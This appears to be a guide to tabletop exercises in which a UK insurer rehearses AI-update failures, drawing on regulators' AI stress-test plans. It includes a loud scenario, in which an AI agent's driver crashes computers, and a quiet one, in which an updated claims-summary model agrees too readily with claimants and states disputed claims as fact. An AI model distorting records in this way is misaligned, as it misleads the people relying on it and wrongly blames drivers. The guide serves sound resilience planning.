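The UK Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, called on the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks set off by automated systems. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) quotes the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, as saying she did "not feel confident that our financial system is prepared" for a major AI incident.

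The Bank's deputy governor for financial stability replied on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable but rejected the charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. She did not promise a separate AI test. The Bank was adding AI scenarios to its existing cyber and operational tests, and was studying whether AI agents that trade in markets might all react to a shock in the same way. She also pointed to two "severe-but-plausible" scenarios from an industry task force, both about attackers who use AI.

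According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the FCA's reply dealt mostly with its services for firms that want to experiment with AI and with a review of retail finance. By October the FCA was more direct. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA, in its first observations on good and poor practice, told firms to stress-test their AI systems and plan for failure. The FCA also confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses.

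The Bank of England's main tool is a stress test for cyber and operational disruption, offered to systemically important firms in rotation. According to the Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, the 2026 round covers disruption at a cloud provider and other third parties, and the Bank will publish findings in summer 2027. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the 2027 round will include a scenario about frontier AI, the most capable models. The authorities will also rehearse in December how to coordinate when several such incidents happen at once. Both plans centre on cybersecurity. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that AI turmoil was one option for the Bank's next system-wide exercise, but that nothing had been decided.

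In July the Bank of England said it expected better AI to make financial firms update their software more often and warned that those updates could themselves cause disruption, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). The Bank also has an older precedent for a scenario in which a fault leaves systems running. In 2022 it asked providers and users of a retail payments scheme to model a disruption that damaged data integrity.

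### From an incident to a scenario

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, offers a useful model for the scenario's format. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (July 2026) contains three invented scenarios. Each opens with three short entries on the attacker, the motive and the target, followed by a narrative that includes the effects on banks, their customers and the wider system. The ESRB orders the scenarios by severity and does not assign likelihoods to them.

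All three scenarios are attacks, so their content is of little use here, but an exercise about a faulty update also needs the weak signals and wrong information that two of them include. In one, large banks notice anomalies in their systems and mostly dismiss them as noise while everything keeps working. In another, threat intelligence is right that a powerful model will leak but wrong about whom the attackers will target.

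For a faulty update, the three opening entries become the vendor and its product, the reason for the change, and the systems that receive it. The reason should be a good one, as it was for the changes that went wrong at CrowdStrike, OpenAI and Google. The ESRB's narratives contain no clock times or decisions for players, so the writer has to add a timed list of injects.

The writer first describes a real incident in a few sentences, without names. For the CrowdStrike crash, this might be: "A supplier sends a small file to every customer at once through a channel they trust. The file crashes their computers. The supplier withdraws it within two hours, but the computers stay broken." The writer then replaces the product with one that the organisation uses or plans to use, and sets five values, taking some from the public record, some from the organisation's own records, and assuming the rest.

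| Value | From a real case | From the insurer's own records | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 78 minutes without stages (CrowdStrike), about a day (GPT-4o) | How many computers are on at a given hour, and whether its software names an alias | How often a new product fetches updates |
| Loudness | A blue screen, or complaints that build up over days or weeks | The current error rate of its summaries | How far accuracy falls, and on which claims |
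| Access | A kernel driver can stop the machine, and an agent can delete its user's files | What permissions each product has | What a product it has not yet bought will be able to do |
| Reversal | 78 minutes to withdraw a file, about 24 hours to replace GPT-4o | Whether the old model version is still available | Whether the provider agrees to go back |
| Work left to re-check | Nearly 11 days until 99% of CrowdStrike's sensors were online | How long one repair takes, and whether logs name the model version | How many wrong summaries changed a decision |

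The insurer can measure some of these values itself. For example, a technician can time a repair on one spare laptop in an afternoon. The fall in accuracy is the hardest value to set, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published a usable figure for the faults of 2025. A smaller fall can do more damage because it takes longer to detect. A three-point fall takes the insurer 12 days to detect and leaves 7,200 extra wrong summaries, while a one-point fall, by the same formula, takes about 98 days and leaves about 19,600. The facilitator should therefore label the figure as an assumption and, if time allows, ask the team what it would do if the fall were smaller.

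The players should include both technicians and people who can spend money and stop services. FIN's *FCA publishes good practice examples from Cyber Coordination Group* reports the FCA's view that sustained involvement of senior managers in exercises materially improves their decisions and communication in live incidents. For the insurer, that means an executive and the heads of claims, IT, communications, compliance and supplier contracts. The facilitator plays the vendor.

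### The loud scenario: an AI agent that stops every computer

- Vendor and product: the supplier of an AI agent that fills in forms and files documents for staff. The insurer has installed it on all 40,000 computers.
- Reason for the change: after another company's agent deleted customers' files, the supplier added a kernel driver that records what its agent changes, so that staff can undo mistakes. Today's file updates the list of folders the driver protects.
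- Who receives it: every customer at once, at 10:00 on a Tuesday.

The driver cannot read the new list and stops Windows. About 2,000 laptops are off, and the other 38,000 computers crash. The supplier withdraws the file after 80 minutes, but this does little to help computers that have already crashed. At 15 minutes per computer, the insurer's 200 technicians need about four days to repair them.

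| Time | Inject | Decision | A good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:10 | Every office reports blue screens. The service desk's computers have crashed too, but mobile phones work | Who declares an incident, and how do they reach the others? | The duty manager declares one at once, without waiting for a cause, and calls people from a printed list |
| 10:25 | The security team suspects an attack and wants to disconnect the company from the internet | Disconnect? | The team asks what changed on the computers that morning, calls the suppliers concerned and sets a time to decide. It knows that disconnecting would also stop computers from fetching a repair |
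| 10:40 | A photograph of one blue screen shows the name of the AI agent's driver. About 2,000 staff are off shift | What about computers that are still off? | Someone names the agent's update as the likely cause, and the insurer texts those staff to leave their laptops off |
| 11:20 | The supplier announces that it has "fixed the issue" | Tell staff it is over? | The team asks what the fix does for a computer that has already crashed, and tries restarting 20 of them before it announces anything |
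| 11:45 | Restarting rescues one of the 20. The others need BitLocker keys, which administrators look up on computers that have crashed | How do technicians get the keys? | They use the offline copy, or reach the keys from a laptop that stayed off until the supplier withdrew the file |
| 12:30 | Sales, finance and claims each ask to be first | Which computers come first? | The 3,000 that belong to claims handlers, according to a list that managers agreed beforehand |
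| 14:00 | A policyholder with a flooded house needs a hotel tonight. Nobody can open her file | Can anyone pay without a computer? | A handler approves a capped emergency payment under a written authority and records it on a paper form |
| 15:00 | The head of claims expects emergency payments to exceed the firm's impact tolerance by the evening | Tell the regulators now or wait for a full account? | Compliance telephones them now, names the affected service and says what it does not yet know |
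| 16:30 | The first handlers are back. Their AI agents resume interrupted jobs, and one sends a settlement letter twice | Let the agents finish? | The team switches the agents off and lists the unfinished jobs before anyone restarts them |
| Wednesday 09:00 | Roughly two-thirds of the computers are still down. The supplier offers a corrected version for all 40,000 | Accept it? | Only in stages, and only after the supplier explains whether it now releases its configuration files in stages |

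Earlier decisions affect three later points in the scenario. A team that texts the off-shift staff at 10:40 has up to 2,000 working laptops when it needs the keys at 11:45. If the insurer has agreed on the repair order before the exercise, the argument at 12:30 takes a minute, and the handlers' computers are ready by about 16:15. If technicians disable the agent during each repair, nobody receives a second settlement letter.

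The payment at 14:00 is the manual fallback, which protects the customer while the computers are down but leaves the claim unsettled. After the 2022 stress test, the Bank of England similarly concluded that firms should look for another way to pay and also reduce the harm from a missed payment, for instance by giving credit.

Messages can also go out quickly if firms prepare and approve templates in advance, as the FCA suggests. The insurer would want one template for texting staff when email is down and another for its website. The FCA also found that, after the CrowdStrike crash, some firms considered changing how they manage updates from suppliers with deep access to their systems. The AI agent's supplier has that access through the agent's driver, although the insurer bought the product to fill in forms.

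### The quiet scenario: an alias that starts to agree with claimants

- Vendor and product: the provider of the hosted model that writes 20,000 claim summaries a day. The insurer's software requests it by an alias.
- Reason for the change: customers found the old version cold, so the provider trained a warmer one.
- Who receives it: every customer who uses the alias, from a Monday morning. The provider records the move in its changelog and sends no message.

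The new version agrees too readily with claimants. If a file records that a driver "claims the other car ran a red light", the summary now presents this as fact, and it may leave out an engineer's doubts. The dates and amounts stay correct, so software that compares them with the claim file finds no errors. The fault appears almost entirely in claims involving two vehicles, a tenth of the total, because their files contain conflicting accounts. The share of wrong summaries for these claims rises from 10% to 40%, which reduces overall accuracy from 90% to 87%.

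| Working day | Inject | Decision | A good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The dashboard shows 20,000 summaries and no failed requests | None | Nobody could spot the fault from this. The facilitator notes whether anyone asks which model version is running |
| 3 | Handlers rate the summaries higher than last week. A manager proposes halving the daily sample of 150 that staff grade | Halve it? | The team keeps the sample and asks why ratings rose when nobody at the insurer had changed anything |
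| 5 | Payments on two-vehicle claims are 6% above normal. Finance blames icy roads | Accept the explanation? | The team checks whether there are more claims or larger payments, and asks for the graders' results by type of claim |
| 8 | A solicitor complains that the insurer's letter states as fact that her client ran a red light | Treat it as one bad letter? | Someone compares the summary with the claim file, records the error and reads 20 similar summaries |
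| 10 | A fraud investigator finds three more. IT replies that it has made no changes | Close the query? | Someone checks whether the provider has changed anything, starting with its changelog |
| 12, morning | Graders have found 234 wrong summaries out of 1,800, against about 180 normally. The changelog shows that the alias moved on day 1 | Carry on, stop or go back? | The insurer names the previous pinned version in its software that day. Handlers read the full file for two-vehicle claims until the change takes effect |
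| 12, afternoon | The provider replies that the new version scores higher on its own tests, and asks for examples | Wait for it to investigate? | The insurer goes back anyway and sends examples afterwards, without customers' details |
| 13 | The chief executive asks which claims are affected | Can anyone produce a list? | Someone searches the log by the version name returned with each summary, finds 240,000, and puts the 24,000 two-vehicle claims first |
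| 14 | The first checks find overpaid claimants, and drivers whom the insurer wrongly blamed | Who comes first? | The wrongly blamed drivers. The team takes legal advice before it asks anyone to return money |

Players can end this scenario a week early. The daily sample of 150 includes about 15 two-vehicle claims, so staff have graded 75 of these by day 5. The facilitator hands over a sheet of results by type of claim only if someone asks for it. It shows 30 errors among the 75 two-vehicle claims, when seven or eight would be normal. A team that acts on it limits the extra errors to about 3,000, compared with 7,200 after 12 days. The facilitator then skips to the day 12 decisions, using the smaller numbers.

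The scenario includes the day-3 proposal because players may take the higher ratings as good news. OpenAI made a similar mistake in April 2025, when it treated users' approval of the new GPT-4o as a reason to release it.

Players will probably disagree most about day 12. Some will want to switch the model off entirely, which would require about 440 people to read full files all day. Reading only the two-vehicle files would take about 44 people. Neither choice is obviously wrong if the team doubts that the fault is limited to two-vehicle claims. A good answer explains what the team would check to settle that doubt and who would read the files.

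Day 14 is also a compliance problem. The claims service never stopped, but the PRA counts a service with insufficient integrity as outside its impact tolerance, so a team would be wrong to report no disruption just because the model kept running.

### A variant in which the provider keeps the change

In this version the provider announces the new model a week before the alias moves. It publishes test results showing that the new version is friendlier but less faithful to the documents it summarises, much as OpenAI published lower health scores with its GPT-6 Luna update. It will shut down the old version 60 days after the announcement. Players don't have to detect anything, so they spend their time deciding what the insurer will accept.

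1. On day 1 the notice goes to a developer who left the company in the spring. The facilitator asks who else would have seen it. A good answer names a person whose job includes reading such notices, and a deputy.

2. On day 3 staff run 520 old claims through both versions. The new one gets 21 of the 52 two-vehicle claims wrong, and the old one gets five wrong. The team should name the old pinned version in the insurer's software before the alias moves, which leaves it until day 60 to find a longer-term answer.

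3. On day 10 the provider declines to reverse the change because most of its customers prefer the new version. It suggests an instruction telling the model to attribute every disputed statement. The insurer should test this on the same 520 claims, since a prompt may hide a tendency without removing it.

4. On day 25 a rival's model passes the test, but buying it would take three months. The facilitator asks what the insurer will do between the shutdown and the new contract.

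5. On day 45 nobody has decided, and the old version has 15 days left.

The insurer could adopt the new version for everything and accept the errors. It could use the new version only for the 18,000 daily claims that the new version summarises as well as the old one did, and have people read the two-vehicle files. It could also change provider and use extra staff until the switch is complete. Each choice is defensible, but someone with authority has to make it, record the reason and set a review date. The worst outcome is to make no decision before the shutdown on day 60, because the insurer would then move all its claims to a version that it had already found inadequate.

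Many firms would find the fourth step hard. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems respondents rated highly material, and that only a minority had tested their exit plans. The detailed findings cover only the firms that answered and may not hold for the whole sector. Lewis Silkin also notes that model updates now get more attention in contracts. The insurer could ask for a minimum overlap between versions, and running the variant would show how long that overlap has to be.

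Regulators would probably not make the provider reverse its decision. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* reports that the Treasury has now designated nine "critical third parties", and that the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA directly oversee the services these firms provide to the financial sector. This oversight aims to reduce widespread disruption and covers only services that matter to the whole sector, so it is unlikely to extend to a warmer tone in claim summaries.

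### Measuring how well the team did

The insurer can use three measures to compare one exercise with the next. The targets below are starting points, and the insurer should tighten them if its impact tolerances are shorter.

| Measure | Loud scenario | Quiet scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Time until someone suspects the update | From the first crash until a player names a supplier's change as a possible cause. Target: 30 minutes | From the alias's move until a player asks whether the model has changed. Target: 5 working days |
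| Time to a manual fallback | Until a handler can approve an emergency payment without a computer. Target: 4 hours | Until handlers read the full files of the affected claims. Target: the day someone confirms the fault |
| Whether the insurer can list the affected outputs | Every job that the agents left unfinished | Every summary from the new version, with its claim number |

Detecting the fault and suspecting the update are separate steps. In the loud scenario, everyone knows within minutes that the computers have crashed, but the team may lose time suspecting an attack, as some of Cloudflare's engineers did in November 2025. In the quiet scenario, the two steps come close together, because a player who notices that summaries have become worse will probably soon ask why.

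The facilitator measures time by the scenario's clock, so a team that names the agent's update after the 10:40 inject scores about half an hour, no matter how long the discussion took. A passing mention of the possibility does not count until someone agrees to check it.

Players estimate how long their own actions would take, and nobody has to prove those estimates in a tabletop exercise. To test one, someone in IT should list every summary that one model version wrote on a given day while a colleague times the work, either during the session or in the week after it. This will also show whether the log records only the model's alias and not its version. A technician can likewise fetch one recovery key from the offline copy and use it to repair one laptop. These checks take a few hours, and the insurer can use the measured times in the next scenario.

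### Objections to rehearsing past failures

Exercises based on past incidents may prepare people only for a repeat of the last failure. A firm that had rehearsed the CrowdStrike crash would have spent the Microsoft outage of November 2026 looking for a new update, although the faulty change dated from July. Changing the product and the five values partly answers this objection. The loud scenario shares a structure with the CrowdStrike crash, but the crash had no equivalent of the agents' half-finished jobs. Printed contact lists, offline keys and written payment authorities would also help in almost any long failure.

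The method assumes that an update caused the failure. A failure without a recent change, or one in which several AI agents interfere with each other, needs a different starting point, so the insurer should occasionally rehearse an invented scenario or one of the ESRB's narratives. There is also little evidence that the method works. The FCA credits earlier scenario testing with helping firms through the CrowdStrike crash, but it does not say whether those scenarios came from real events.

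Another objection, that crashes teach little about errors of judgement, is correct. A team that rehearses only crashes never has to doubt a system that seems to work, so the insurer should not count a crash scenario as practice for errors of judgement. The response does carry over, because both scenarios require a way to handle claims without the usual system and a list of what the fault affected.

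Players in the quiet scenario expect something to be wrong, unlike handlers on an ordinary Monday. The insurer can reduce this problem by also testing its graders during normal work. A supervisor takes 15 old summaries, rewrites a claimant's statement as an established fact in each, and adds them to the week's grading sample without telling the graders. If the graders mark only four as wrong, the daily sample is less sensitive than the insurer's calculations assume. The supervisor has to keep the altered summaries out of the real claim files. It also helps to sometimes run the quiet scenario without a fault, so that payments rise because the roads really were icy. Otherwise players learn to blame the model every time, and would roll back sound updates in real work.

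People who know the source may also guess the answer. In the loud scenario, this affects only part of the exercise. A player who says "this is CrowdStrike again" at 10:10 spoils the measure of suspicion, but 38,000 computers are still down and the team still needs keys, a repair order and a way to pay the policyholder with the flooded house. The writer can also change a value so that the remembered solution fails. CrowdStrike's customers repaired their computers by deleting one file, but in the insurer's version the agent's tamper protection could restore that file at the next start, so technicians would have to disable the agent first.

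Guessing the fault does more harm in the quiet scenario, because recognising it is most of the exercise. The injects begin with payments, weather and a solicitor's letter, and none of them mentions flattery. If a player still suspects an over-agreeable model on day 3, the facilitator can ask what evidence would confirm it and who could produce it that day. A player who remembers GPT-4o but cannot say how to check the insurer's own summaries has not solved the problem. A colleague who knows these cases too well can help write the injects instead of playing.
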